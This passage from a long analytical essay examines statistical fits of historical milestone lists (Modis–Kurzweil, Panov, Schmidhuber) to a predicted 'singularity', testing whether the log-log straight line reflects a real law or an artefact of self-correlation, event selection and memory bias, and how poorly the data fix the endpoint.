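The rest comes from scatter. Suppose one gap takes up a third of the time remaining and the next takes up three-quarters. Two-thirds of the time is left after the first gap and a quarter of that after the second, so one-sixth is left after both. That is an average shrink factor of 2.45 per step. A logarithmic regression uses the geometric mean of the two shares, which is one-half, and so gives a shrink factor of 2.

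| Shrink factor r calculated from | Modis–Kurzweil series | Panov series |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 1.95 | 2.13 |
| Average gap as a share of time remaining | 2.03 | 2.50 |
| First and last dates | 2.12 | 2.65 |

The two lists therefore differ more than one would expect from their values of C. The Modis–Kurzweil series has about 3.1 milestones for each tenfold drop in the time remaining, and Panov's has about 2.4.

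The value of C also depends on a convention about which point in each gap the rate is assigned to, so the 2 in the numerator is not a constant of nature that needs explaining. Korotayev assigns each rate to the start of its gap. He reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin in which assigning it to the middle brings C for the Panov series closer to 1 than to 2.

### Two lists with no source in common

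Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts when he first saw these lists. He objected to many of the descriptions and dates, and to the choice of milestones. He changed his mind after fitting the curves himself, because two people working separately had produced almost the same equation.

Korotayev argues in detail that the two compilations are independent. Neither compiler knew of the other's work, and Panov first read Modis's article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Modis relied on English-language publications by Western scientists. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 are Russian works, nine are Western works in Russian translation and three are in English. The two bibliographies share no sources. Panov's English paper added some references, including articles in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used. Korotayev therefore took his dates from the earlier Russian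 version, to preserve what he calls "the purity of experiment".

The lists themselves also differ, and only the origin of life has the same name and date in both. Korotayev finds the match especially weak between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. These are all the entries for that period:

| Modis–Kurzweil series | Years ago | Panov series | Years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mammals, birds, dinosaurs | 210 million | Reptiles revolution | 235 million |
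| First flowering plants | 139 million | – | – |
| First primates, asteroid collision | 54.6 million | Mammals revolution, end of the dinosaurs | 66 million |
| First hominids | 28.5 million | Spread of the apes | 22.5 million |
| First orangutan | 16.5 million | – | – |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | First members of the human line | 4.4 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | First stone tools | 1.8 million |
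| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 650,000 |
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | Standardised stone tools | 400,000 |
| Differentiation of human DNA types | 200,000 | – | – |

Despite these differences, the fits have endpoints two years apart, exponents of 1.003 and 1.01, and nearly equal values of R². Neither compiler had tried to fit this equation. Korotayev was most impressed that both exponents were so close to 1. He adds that an equation published in 1960 for world population has an exponent of 0.99 and an endpoint in 2026, though he attributes much of the agreement between the dates to coincidence.

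The match in the table is better than Korotayev acknowledges. Each of Panov's seven dates is within about 25 per cent of one of Modis's, which is inside the 30 per cent that Panov considers harmless. Several of these matches could be due to chance, because Modis's dates are only about a factor of two apart. But the end of the dinosaurs and the first stone tools appear by name in both columns.

The overlap is much greater for the last 40,000 years, where all nine of Panov's entries have a counterpart in the Modis–Kurzweil series, usually the same episode under another name. These recent milestones mainly determine the endpoint, because moving it by two years changes the interval between it and any milestone more than 20,000 years old by less than one part in ten thousand. So the endpoints of 2027 and 2029 come mainly from the part of history where the lists are most alike. This similarity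 doesn't require shared sources, since two authors can learn the same sequence of agriculture, writing, Greece, Rome, printing and steam from different books.

Panov's sources also make his result less surprising. According to Panov, Diakonov had already written that social evolution was accelerating towards a "singularity of history" in the near future, and Kapitza had proposed that the periods of human history shorten by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Panov adopted their periods for the human part of his list and found a factor of 2.67, so for that part his fit mostly recovers a pattern his sources had already described.

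The exponents are also weaker evidence than Korotayev thinks, because lists this short can follow a single power law over such a wide range only if its exponent is very close to 1.

### Later comparisons, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Korotayev and David LePoire, of Argonne National Laboratory, edited a volume of studies on these trends. In *The Singularity in Big History*, they summarise the contributors' interpretations, which range from a technological singularity to a logistic slowdown to no pattern at all. LePoire's earlier work favours a slowdown. Korotayev quotes him as counting three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation) and suggesting that three more should follow if these form the first half of a logistic curve.

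Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, applies the same method to the early universe, where milestones become rarer with time. In his fit, the event rate equals a constant divided by the time since the Big Bang, with an R² of 0.999996. Korotayev sees a perfect symmetry between this slowdown and the acceleration on Earth, and takes it as a sign that both processes follow the same law. He credits LePoire with a first comparison of the two patterns, in a 2014 conference talk.

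Modis has made a new list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) treats AI as comparable in importance to the internet and expects the next such milestone around 2050 to 2052. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) gives the dates, including 1995 for the internet and 2023 for AI. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Over the whole list, the gaps shrink by an average factor of about 2.2 from one to the next, close to the value for the older series, though the two lists share an author and many events.

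Modis again fits a bell-shaped curve against milestone number, this time to the first thirteen milestones, and reports an R² of 0.980. This value is not comparable with Korotayev's 0.9989. It is calculated from the rates themselves, not their logarithms, so the last few milestones largely determine it and the first nine have little effect.

The 2050 forecast comes from this curve. AI has no measured rate yet, so Modis takes it from the fitted bell curve, which is close to its peak there and gives about one milestone every 27 years. Adding 27 years to 2023 gives 2050. After that, the rate declines and the gaps between milestones grow longer, so the curve has no endpoint.

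## Would a list with no law behind it give the same line?

Korotayev takes exponents within about one per cent of 1 and R² values of 0.999 as signs of a law. Critics of the charts suspect that a straight line would have appeared anyway. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a response to Kurzweil's book, objects that log-log charts make it fairly easy to get something that looks like one. To check, one can invent a list whose dates follow no pattern and fit it the same way. The invented list has the same slope as the real ones and an R² nearly as high, but its points lie much further from the line.

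### Why the slope comes out near −1

Let f be the share of the time remaining that a gap takes up. For the steam engine in the Modis–Kurzweil series, f is 125/254, or 0.49. The gap equals f · x, so the event rate y is 1/(f · x). In logarithms,

ln y = −ln x − ln f

The first term on the right is a line with a slope of exactly −1, whatever the milestones are. Their spacing affects a point's height above that line only through f. Every milestone on the list falls before the endpoint, so no gap can be longer than the time remaining, and f lies between 0 and 1. All the points therefore lie on or above the line y = 1/x. They can be any distance above it, but a point is ten times as high as the line only when its gap is a tenth of the time remaining, and the rates on Modis's list span eight powers of ten.

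The slope can differ much from −1 only if f drifts as the endpoint approaches, and a list of a few dozen milestones allows little drift. Even a slope of −0.9 would need f to change about sixfold across a list spanning eight tenfold steps.

Statisticians call this self-correlation, because the two plotted quantities share a component. The time remaining at a milestone is the sum of the gap that follows it, all later gaps, and the time from the last milestone to the endpoint. A long gap therefore always means a long time remaining.

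The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) considers the case where f never changes. Suppose someone draws a timeline with evenly spaced ticks at 10, 100, 1,000 years ago and so on, and places events at regular distances along it. The ratio between neighbouring dates is always the same, so each gap is a fixed fraction of the age. On Kurzweil's axes, these events fall exactly on a straight line solely because of the choice of timeline.

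### The same arithmetic in evolutionary biology

Biologists have argued about a similar chart for forty years. To measure how fast a trait such as tooth size evolves, they divide the difference between an ancestral and a descendant population by the time between them. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed that these rates fall steeply as the interval gets longer. Stephen Jay Gould called the curve "a psychological and mathematical artifact" in the title of his 1984 reply.

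The interval is both the horizontal axis and the denominator of the rate, so the rate falls with a slope of −1 even if the amount of change is unrelated to the interval's length. *Fluctuating selection* reports a slope close to −1 for intervals of up to ten million generations, and notes that change unrelated to elapsed time would produce this slope with an r² of about 0.5. In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024) find the pattern in data ranging from genomes to fossils. They show that errors of the same size at every interval are enough to produce a hyperbola, and that the pattern remains when they randomise the amounts of change.

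Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, lists other proposed causes. Evolution may reverse direction, so changes cancel over long intervals, and there are limits on the slowest rate anyone can detect and the fastest that is feasible. Reversals have no counterpart in the milestone charts, because a count of milestones never goes backwards. The limits do, because a compiler leaves out events that seem too small to count.

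In biology the slope can still be informative, because the amount of change may grow with time. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* gives expected slopes of 0 if a trait keeps changing in one direction, −0.5 if it changes at random and −1 if it stays put. The study reports 4,747 rates for the human lineage, measured in haldanes (standard deviations per generation). Their median slope is −0.712, which differs significantly from all three values. In a milestone chart, the numerator is always one milestone, so the slope can't distinguish between processes in this way.

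A biologist can avoid the problem by plotting the amount of change against time, and the equivalent for milestones is to plot f against the time remaining. In the Modis–Kurzweil series, f averages 0.50 over the first nine gaps, 0.54 over the next nine and 0.51 over the last eight. The time remaining accounts for 99.89 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the rate, but only about 1 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of f. A law with a constant shrink factor would also make the plot of f flat, so the 1 per cent isn't evidence against such a law. But the slope and the correlation are no longer evidence for it either, which leaves only the narrow range of f as possible evidence.

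### Twenty-six random gaps

An invented list with no pattern has random dates that are equally dense in every order of magnitude of time before 2029. To match Modis's list, it should run from 10 billion years before 2029 to 34 years before it. The natural logarithm of the ratio of those two times is 19.5, so the 26 gaps between dates average 0.75 each on a natural-log scale.

Call the logarithmic distance from one milestone to the next d. If the dates are random, d has an exponential distribution with an average of 0.75. The time remaining shrinks from x to x · e^(−d), so f = 1 − e^(−d). The scatter around the line is the variance of ln f, which works out as

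(1 − 1/(1 + 4/3)²) + (1/4 − 1/(2 + 4/3)²) + (1/9 − 1/(3 + 4/3)²) + … = 1.11

where 4/3 is one divided by 0.75. The variance of ln x, calculated from Modis's dates, is about 32. On a patternless list, the distance to the next milestone doesn't depend on how much time remains, so the two variances add up to the variance of ln y. R² is the part that comes from ln x:

R² = 32/(32 + 1.11) = 0.97

For a list with no pattern in its dates, the expected slope is −1, give or take about 0.04. Such a list would therefore give a straight line that most readers would find convincing.

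The wide range of dates keeps R² high, as it does on the real list. If the dates covered two tenfold steps instead of eight, the same scatter would give an R² of about 0.6. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) makes a related complaint about Kurzweil's charts, on which R² appears as "a stamp of quality control", and constructs an example in which R² is 1.000 although the curve plainly misses the trend of the data.

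On the real list, f ranges only from 0.34 to 0.75. The variance of its logarithm is 0.037, and 1 − 0.037/32 gives 0.9989, the value Korotayev reports.

| | Patternless list (expected) | Modis–Kurzweil series |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −1 | −1.003 |
| R² | 0.97 | 0.9989 |
| Variance of ln f | 1.11 | 0.037 |
| Typical distance of a gap from the line | factor of 2.9 | factor of 1.2 |
| C | 3.3 | about 2 |
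| Gaps shorter than a third of the time remaining | 11 of 26 | none |
| Gaps longer than three-quarters of it | 4 of 26 | none |

The lists have similar R² values, but the real one has thirty times less scatter. A random gap has a 42 per cent chance of taking up between a third and three-quarters of the time remaining, so the chance that all 26 gaps would do so is about one in five billion. This understates the chance, because the one-third and three-quarters limits were taken from the list itself, but even a generous correction would not make chance a plausible explanation. Panov's list is just as regular, with a variance of about 0.03, compared with about 1.0 for a patternless list of the same length and range.

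The artefact therefore explains the line's slope but not how closely the milestones fit it. Their even spacing on the logarithmic axis could come from history or from how people choose milestones for the lists.

### How merging events evens out the gaps

Most of the difference comes from short gaps. On a patternless list, about three of the 26 gaps would be shorter than a tenth of the time remaining. These few would produce much of the scatter because the vertical axis is logarithmic. A compiler who merges neighbouring events removes these short gaps. Modis counts modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane as one milestone. If he had counted them separately, there would have been several very short gaps around 1900.

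Suppose the dates are still random, except that the time remaining must shrink by a factor of at least 1.5 from one milestone to the next. With the same number of milestones over the same range, this rule removes almost all of the extra scatter. The variance of ln f falls from 1.11 to about 0.06, and R² rises to 0.998. The factor of 1.5 comes from the closest pair on Modis's list, so the calculation doesn't predict the scatter independently, but it does show that a random list needs only a small constraint to look like a real one.

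Modis's procedure, which used widening bins and one milestone per cluster, was a stronger constraint than a minimum distance between milestones. Two simple cases show how it can affect dates with no pattern. In both, the bins are equally wide on a logarithmic axis, with an average width of 0.75.

| How each bin gets its date | Variance of ln f |
|---|---|
| One random date from the bin | about 0.17 |
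| The average of eleven random dates | about 0.007 |
| Modis–Kurzweil series | 0.037 |

Modis's pool has roughly eleven dates per milestone. His actual result lies between the two cases, which is reasonable because the dates in a cluster are not independent. Several of the thirteen lists date the same event, so eleven dates may refer to only two or three events.

Bins like these also determine the shrink factor. If each bin is twice as wide as the next more recent one and supplies one milestone, the gaps halve on average, whatever the events are. Modis says the bins in the newer 14-milestone study grow geometrically. For the 56 events that at least two of its sources name, each milestone's date is the average of the dates in its bin.

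Modis would answer that he fitted the bins to clusters visible in the histogram. That is a fair defence if the clusters are real. Agriculture, for instance, is not an effect of binning, and many lists put it at about the same time. But even real clusters don't establish that the distances between them are regular, because the compiler still decides whether two nearby peaks count as one milestone or two.

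Panov used no histogram, so binning can't explain why his points lie so close to the line. He divided the past into phases that each began with a revolution, and a phase that ended almost as soon as it began would be unlikely to count. For the human part, he also adopted Kapitza's shrinking periods. This way of choosing milestones is looser than a binning rule, and nobody can calculate how much scatter it removes. The minimum-distance example suggests that a mild preference for well-separated revolutions would be enough to keep the points that close to the line.

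### The choice of events

Before Kurzweil's book appeared, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re* (2001) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve. In his first counterexample, a pessimist lists Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and concludes that space exploration is winding down.

His second is closer to the milestone charts. It lists American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. The first two gaps are 85 and 59 years, and several of the later movements fall within about a decade of each other. Lanier remembers that in the 1960s moral progress seemed to be heading for a singularity in about 1969. He accepts that the progress was real and sped up for a while. It did not keep speeding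 up, and the list gave no reason to expect that it would.

The biologist PZ Myers objected to the older part of Kurzweil's chart. He argued that if the origins of mammals, primates and humans count as steps towards a singularity, one could make a similar list for the ancestors of cows, and cows would keep pace with us for the first few billion years. The same objection applies to Modis's list between the end of the dinosaurs and the first rock art, where the entries include the first primates, the first hominids, the first orangutan, the split between chimpanzees and humans, *Homo sapiens* and the differentiation of human DNA types. Most of these are branching points near the human line of descent that a list for cows would leave out, and the distinctions get finer as the line approaches modern humans.

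A similar problem arises in research on rates. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, which compares 573 cultural rates with 503 biological ones, points out that studies of longer intervals tend to use broader categories and ignore the change within them. Milestone lists do the same. A milestone from a billion years ago is the appearance of multicellular life as a whole, one from five million years ago is the separation of two ape species, and one from around 1950 is the transistor. If the compiler's standard for a major step loosens towards the present, milestones will crowd together there even if change has been steady.

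### Memory as an explanation

Schmidhuber, who published one of these series, also proposed the best-known explanation of why the pattern might be an illusion. He first derived his endpoint of 2040 in *The New AI* by extrapolating from a few great moments in computing, and called the result "a very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". He then applied the same date to the last 40,000 years and found that the main events fell near successive halvings of the time remaining before it.

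How surprising this is depends on how many events he had to choose from. A tolerance of ten per cent either way around each date covers 29 per cent of the logarithmic axis. If a writer knows ten important events in each halving interval, spread evenly on that axis, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one falls close enough to a given date. The chance of finding a match for all eleven of Schmidhuber's dates is then about 70 per cent. Some of the events he lists don't meet his own tolerance. He puts the Reformation eight lifetimes, or 640 years, before 2040, but it began in 1517, which is 523 years before.

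In the essay *2006*, Schmidhuber suggests that, as a general rule, individuals and whole societies give the same amount of memory to each of a series of intervals that grow exponentially towards the past. Events between two and four lifetimes ago would then get about as much memory as events between four and eight. Only a few memories from each interval would survive, so they would lie at roughly equal distances on a logarithmic axis. The resulting list is patternless if each survivor is random, but more regularly spaced if each interval keeps exactly one.

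Schmidhuber also mentions a rule he describes as similar, in which the memory given to all events older than n years is proportional to 1/n. But only the first rule could explain the published fits. It puts the same number of milestones in every tenfold span, which gives an exponent of 1. The second puts a tenth as many in each span as in the next more recent one, which gives an exponent of 2 and leaves the deep past almost empty.

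Schmidhuber (2012) imagines how the illusion might have looked to a historian in 1525. Western printing dates from about 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation came about 24 years after that. By halving the gaps to 12, 6 and 3 years, the historian would expect history to converge around 1540. Schmidhuber also discloses that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the singularity, which could have led him to notice patterns that suit him. He still leaves open whether the acceleration is real or a by-product of memory.

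*Computing historical consciousness* (Pollmann and Baayen, 2001) gives some evidence of how attention to the past fades. It counts mentions of years in ten collections of newspaper texts in six languages, covering 1930 to 1990 in all ten collections and 1200 to 1993 in six of them. In each collection, the number of mentions was inversely proportional to the year's distance from the present, so a year two centuries back would get half as many mentions as a year one century back. The exponent is 1, as in the milestone fits, though nobody wrote these texts to show acceleration.

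Pollmann and Baayen found that the curve hardly depends on when the newspaper collection originated, or on its language or culture. That fits a habit of paying more attention to years close to one's own better than it fits a real increase in events each year up to some fixed date. They describe the pattern as a kind of forgetting, in which older events become harder to connect with the present.

The match isn't exact. Pollmann and Baayen report a break at about 50 years, with older events fading differently from recent ones. A study of Google Books, quoted in *Personal Essays & Culture*, found that mentions of "1951" stayed high for three years and then took fifteen more to fall by half. If they had been inversely proportional to age from the start, they would have halved between the third year and the sixth. The same study found half-lives of 32 years for "1880" and only 10 for "1973", so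 the speed of forgetting has also changed.

The newspaper counts also cover only about 800 years, the most recent third of the logarithmic axis on Kurzweil's chart. For earlier events, the memory hypothesis assumes that people treat the Cambrian explosion much as they treat the fall of Rome. Being mentioned in a newspaper is also different from being listed among the great events of all time. The counts therefore show that a habit of the right form exists over the period measured, but its effect on the older milestones is unknown.

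### Why agreement between lists doesn't settle it

Kurzweil answers the charge that he cherry-picked his points by using fourteen different lists, whose authors were not trying to prove his case and mostly didn't discuss acceleration. The points spread out somewhat because the lists give different dates for events such as the start of agriculture or language, but a straight line still appears.

This answers the suspicion that one enthusiast chose the events to fit. But fourteen patternless lists would also give fourteen lines with a slope of about −1, so the slope alone isn't evidence of a law.

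The lists are also less independent than Kurzweil makes them sound. Modis, who assembled them, wrote in *The Singularity Myth* that he had tried to find independent sources and "did not succeed very well". Boyer's list arrived without dates, so Modis added them. He also included a list of his own guesses, and he says the other twelve lists heavily influenced both those guesses and the dates he gave Boyer's list. One source was a biology professor's class assignment, posted on the internet. Kurzweil then added Modis's merged list to the others, counting an average of the earlier sources as a fifteenth source.

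The 14-milestone study has similar difficulties. One of its four full lists came from ChatGPT, a language model trained on large amounts of human writing, and Modis checked and edited the list. The outside scientists who contributed saw the existing list first, and each suggested only one or two additions.

Modis and Panov worked separately, which makes a better case for independence and rules out copying. But they could still share a habit, just as the newspaper curve had the same form in all six languages. Two educated people writing around 2000 would know far more about the twentieth century than about the twelfth, and would feel that a history of everything should reach their own time. Schmidhuber similarly says that the historians Kurzweil relies on are all contemporaries and presumably share the same bias.

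Events chosen by a rule that ignores their dates, or lists compiled in other centuries, would be a better test than more lists of the same kind. If the gaps follow a law, lists compiled in 1800 and 2000 should give about the same endpoint. If the pattern comes from memory, the endpoint should depend on when the list was compiled. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800, with the singularity due at once.

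## How well do the data fix the endpoint and the curve?

Kevin Kelly, who writes The Technium, bases the Franklin example on a general claim about logarithmic charts. He says that any log-log graph has its singularity at time zero, which on Kurzweil's chart is the year someone draws it. He is right for a line with a slope of one, for the same reason that Drum's extended line ended in the present.

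Kelly extends the argument to ordinary axes, using a drawing by Philip Winston. An exponential curve looks vertical at the right-hand edge of the page, but if the curve continues for ten more years, the old vertical stretch looks flat and a new one appears. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later and added that the singularity "will always appear as if it is about to happen".

That is true of an exponential, which has no special date, but a hyperbola has one that stays the same no matter when someone draws the chart. Whether Franklin's chart would have been straight also depends on his milestones. With Modis's dates and ages measured from 1800, the gap between the Renaissance and the next milestone is 93 per cent of the Renaissance's age. No gap on the list is as large a share of the time from its first milestone to 2029. But the Renaissance point would be only about a quarter of a tenfold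 step from the line, and Franklin could have removed that deviation by adding one or two milestones from his own century.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) rejects both Drum's extension of the chart, which he calls "utterly invalid", and Kelly's use of it. He adds that even on an ordinary time axis, one should extend a trend only after checking that the technologies behind it will not reach a limit. Washington Monthly reported that he had pointed Drum to a chart of how long the public took to adopt the telephone, television and mobile phone as an example of suitable axes. He also tells Kelly that infinity is beside the point, because he compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outsider can hardly see past even though densities there are finite.

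Although Kurzweil is right that an axis of years before the present cannot show future dates, an axis of time remaining includes the dates between the newest milestone and the endpoint. A fitted hyperbola therefore makes definite forecasts, but the milestone dates hardly distinguish one endpoint from another. Setting the endpoint at 2000 instead of 2029 lowers the R² of the Modis–Kurzweil fit only from 0.9989 to 0.9986.

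### Which milestones fix the endpoint

Moving the endpoint from 2029 to 2129 adds a hundred years to every milestone's time remaining. On a logarithmic chart thirty centimetres wide that spans nine powers of ten, this moves a milestone from a million years ago by about a thousandth of a millimetre. Agriculture moves by about a tenth of a millimetre, the steam engine by five millimetres, and the transistor by twelve. Most of the points barely move, and R² is still 0.998.

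The old milestones help to fix the line's slope and height. Once those are known, the endpoint depends mainly on the few points that move appreciably when it shifts. If x is the time remaining in years, a one-year shift in the endpoint changes the logarithm of x by about 1/x, and in a least-squares fit a point's influence on the endpoint is proportional to the square of that change. The last gap, from the transistor to the internet, has about two-thirds of the total influence. The gap before it has a quarter and the one after the steam engine has 6 per cent, which leaves less than 2 per cent for the other 23 gaps.

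Small decisions about recent events therefore matter a great deal. Modis's most recent milestone combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome and is dated 1995. If he had dated it by the completion of the genome in 2003, the last gap would be 53 years instead of 45, and the endpoint would be about nine years later. An eight-year error in the date of the first stone tools would have no effect.

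The usual confidence interval comes from moving the endpoint in each direction until the fit becomes significantly worse, which here means until the sum of squared deviations has risen by 19 per cent. For the Modis–Kurzweil series, with C and β free to adjust, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2003 to 2073, and R² is 0.9987 at both ends. The interval is a rough guide because the calculation assumes independent deviations, and these are not quite independent. Neighbouring gaps share a date, so an error in that date lengthens one gap and shortens the other.

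The exponent is much better determined. The standard error of a slope is the typical scatter of the points divided by their spread along the horizontal axis. In the Modis–Kurzweil series, the scatter is 0.20 in natural logarithms and the spread (the square root of the summed squared distances of ln x from its average) is 29. Their ratio is 0.007, so β is 1.003 ± 0.007. For the Panov series, the same calculation gives 1.010 ± 0.008.

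At two standard errors, both ranges include values below and above 1, so the data can't show whether the number of milestones before the endpoint would be finite or infinite. The estimates of the exponent and the endpoint also depend slightly on each other, because a later endpoint needs a steeper line. Fitting both together raises the standard error of the first exponent to about 0.008. An endpoint of 2129 would go with an exponent of 1.024.

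### The published endpoints

The table includes a date for the exponential curve that Modis fitted against milestone number. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he calculates that this curve gives a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. He adds that the uncertainty could easily be more than 20 years.

| Endpoint | Milestones | Method |
|---|---|---|
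| 1981 | Periods of human history | A Russian cybernetic model with a fixed shrink factor of about 15 |
| 2004 ± 15 | Panov series | Panov: constant shrink factor, fitted against milestone number |
| 2016 ± 3 | Panov series | Bellina and colleagues: straight line through the last gap |
| 2022–2023 | Modis's 28 milestones | Modis: exponential in milestone number |
| 2027 | Panov series | Korotayev: power law in the time remaining |
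| 2029 | Modis–Kurzweil series | Korotayev: power law in the time remaining |
| 2040 | Schmidhuber's series | Schmidhuber: date taken from the history of computing, then matched to other events |
| 2058 ± 18 | Modis–Kurzweil series | Bellina and colleagues: straight line through the last gap |

Korotayev fitted two lists in the same way and got dates only two years apart, which he found impressive. But three ways of fitting Panov's list alone have produced 2004, 2016 and 2027, a range of 23 years. The 1981 date depends less on the milestones than the other dates do, because the model's shrink factor comes from work on biological systems.

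Much of the disagreement about Panov's list comes from the shrink factor r. The time from the newest milestone to the endpoint equals the last gap divided by r − 1. Panov's newest milestone is the end of the communist bloc in 1991, and the gap before it is 41 years. His own shrink factor of 2.67 would put the endpoint 25 years later, in 2016, while the 2.13 that follows from Korotayev's C would put it 36 years later, in 2027. Panov's endpoint of 2004 is earlier than both because his fitted line doesn't have to pass through the newest point.

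Bellina and colleagues refitted the data to test a combinatorial model of innovation. They fitted a straight line to the gaps, rather than their logarithms, as a function of age, and forced it through the last gap. For the Modis–Kurzweil series, the last gap is 45 years and the slope is 0.513, so the endpoint comes 45/0.513, or about 88, years after that gap starts. Each extra year in the last gap would make the endpoint almost two years later.

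They also started the 88 years from the wrong date. Their list gives Modis's ages as years before 2020, which puts the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1970. Modis counts from 2000, so the 88 years should start in 1950 and the endpoint should be about 2038. The Panov result doesn't have this problem, because they converted its recent dates correctly.

The stated errors are hard to reconcile with each other. In the Modis–Kurzweil refit, uncertainty in the slope accounts for only about one year of the stated 18-year error. If the last gap is as uncertain as a typical gap on the list, about 20 per cent, that uncertainty alone accounts for nearly all 18 years. The same reasoning gives an error of about 12 years for the Panov series, four times the stated 3. Bellina and colleagues themselves call a reliable estimate "almost impossible" and say that the result depends strongly on where the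 list stops.

### Stopping the list earlier

According to the 1960 paper that fitted a hyperbola to world population, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, using population data up to the year 800. Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have put it 30 years ahead.

The milestone lists allow the same test, which is to remove the newest milestones, calculate an endpoint from the rest, and check whether it moves. If the time remaining halves at each step, the endpoint is as far after the newest milestone as that milestone is after the one before it. Modis's list has 2,470 years between writing and the age of Buddha and the Greek city states, so a list ending with that age, in about 440 BC, gives an endpoint of 2033.

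The last column below uses all the gaps up to each milestone, instead of only the last gap, in a least-squares fit with β fixed at 1. The ranges are one standard error.

| Newest milestone on the list | Year | Endpoint from the last gap | Endpoint from all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, city states, Buddha | 440 BC | 2033 | 1855 ± 900 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 560 | 1557 | 1570 ± 380 |
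| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 2362 | 2074 ± 270 |
| Steam engine | 1775 | 2089 | 2078 ± 120 |
| Modern physics | 1900 | 2025 | 2031 ± 50 |
| DNA structure, transistor | 1950 | 2000 | 2003 ± 20 |
| Internet | 1995 | 2040 | 2027 ± 14 |

The last gap alone is a poor guide to the endpoint. The list ending in 560 gives 1557, which falls in the long stretch between the Renaissance and the steam engine, where Modis has no milestones. Adding the next milestone moves the endpoint by 805 years. The estimates get closer together towards the bottom of the table, but mainly because the gaps get shorter. As a share of the time remaining before 2029, the error in 1950 was 37 per cent, larger than the error in 560. Modis's dates also vary slightly. His 2012 table puts the Industrial Revolution two years later, in 1777, which changes the 2089 estimate to 2093 and the 2025 estimate to 2023.

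The fits to all gaps do better. Each is within about 1.2 standard errors of 2027, so the older part of the list is consistent with the newer part. But the standard errors are so large that, in all but the last three fits, the estimate would have had to miss the 2020s by at least two centuries to contradict an endpoint in that decade.

Neither column is a real forecasting test, because the compiler chose all the milestones in about 2000. Nobody in 560 knew about cells with a nucleus, or could have known which events of the previous thousand years a modern physicist would pick. A list compiled in 1461 could not have ended with the milestone dated to that year, because the date is the average of a cluster that includes the discovery of the New World in 1492 and the scientific method, which is later still.

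Hindsight can also make the test succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose people remember events at equal ratios of age, and a compiler in 2000 lists milestones 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years old. Each gap is half the one before, so if the list is cut off at 1500, after a gap of 500 years, the endpoint is 500 years later, in 2000. Cutting it off at 1000 or at the year 0 also gives 2000. The endpoint would be stable only because it is the date of compilation. For Modis's list, 2000 is about two standard errors before the best estimate, which is only weak evidence against this explanation.

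### Curves with no endpoint

All these estimates assume that the curve has an endpoint. Modis argues that it does not, because growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which levels off. By his figures, the difference appears late: when an S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the exponential it first followed is only 15 per cent higher.

His preferred curve for the milestones is the bell-shaped slope of an S-curve, plotted against milestone number and centred on the internet. This bell falls below its early exponential about twice as fast as the S-curve does, but it is only about a tenth below at the Renaissance and a fifth below at the steam engine. By the transistor it is more than half below. A typical gap on the list deviates from the line by 20 per cent, so only the last two or three gaps can distinguish the bell from a curve that keeps rising. An exponential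 fitted separately to the same points is even closer to the bell than the early exponential is.

Modis calls the bell curve's slightly better fit one of his "weak arguments" and relies more on the curves' forecasts, which soon diverge.

A series of exponentials in calendar time could also fit the milestones, although a single exponential fails over the whole list, as Korotayev showed. The economist Robin Hanson describes long-run growth as a sequence of exponential modes, each with a much shorter doubling time than the one before. On a log-log chart, each mode would flatten out and then give way to a steeper one, so several in a row could stay close to a straight line.

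Modis's list has only three complete gaps since the steam engine, of 125, 50 and 45 years. An exponential whose event rate doubles every 113 years gives 121, 56 and 41 years. Korotayev's hyperbola gives 126, 64 and 39 years, which fits the last two gaps slightly worse. An exponential with two adjustable numbers will fit almost any three gaps that shrink steadily, so the close match is hardly evidence for the exponential. But it does mean that the dates since 1775 are no reason to prefer a curve with an endpoint.

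| Curve | Next milestone after 1995 | The one after that | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in milestone number (Modis) | 2009 | 2015 | 2022–2023 |
| Hyperbola (Korotayev's fit) | 2012 | 2020 | 2029 |
| Exponential in calendar time since 1775 | 2026 | 2052 | none |
| Bell curve (Modis) | 2033 | 2078 | none |

R² on logarithmic axes doesn't distinguish between these curves, because the rates span such a huge range that it stays high even when a curve fits the last few gaps badly. If Korotayev's curve were off by a factor of two on the last gap, R² would fall only from 0.9989 to about 0.998. An error of that size would be enough to turn an accelerating rate into a constant one, since the last gap is only a tenth shorter than the one before it.

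Modis gives an example of the same problem from economics. Kurzweil had fitted an exponential to US gross domestic product, with an R² close to 1. Modis fitted an S-curve to the data and compared the two fits by chi-squared, which adds up the squared deviations in units of their expected size. A lower score is better, and the exponential scored 3,250 and the S-curve 1,112. Using chi-squared on the milestones would require a realistic error for each date, and even then the choice between curves would depend on two or three gaps.

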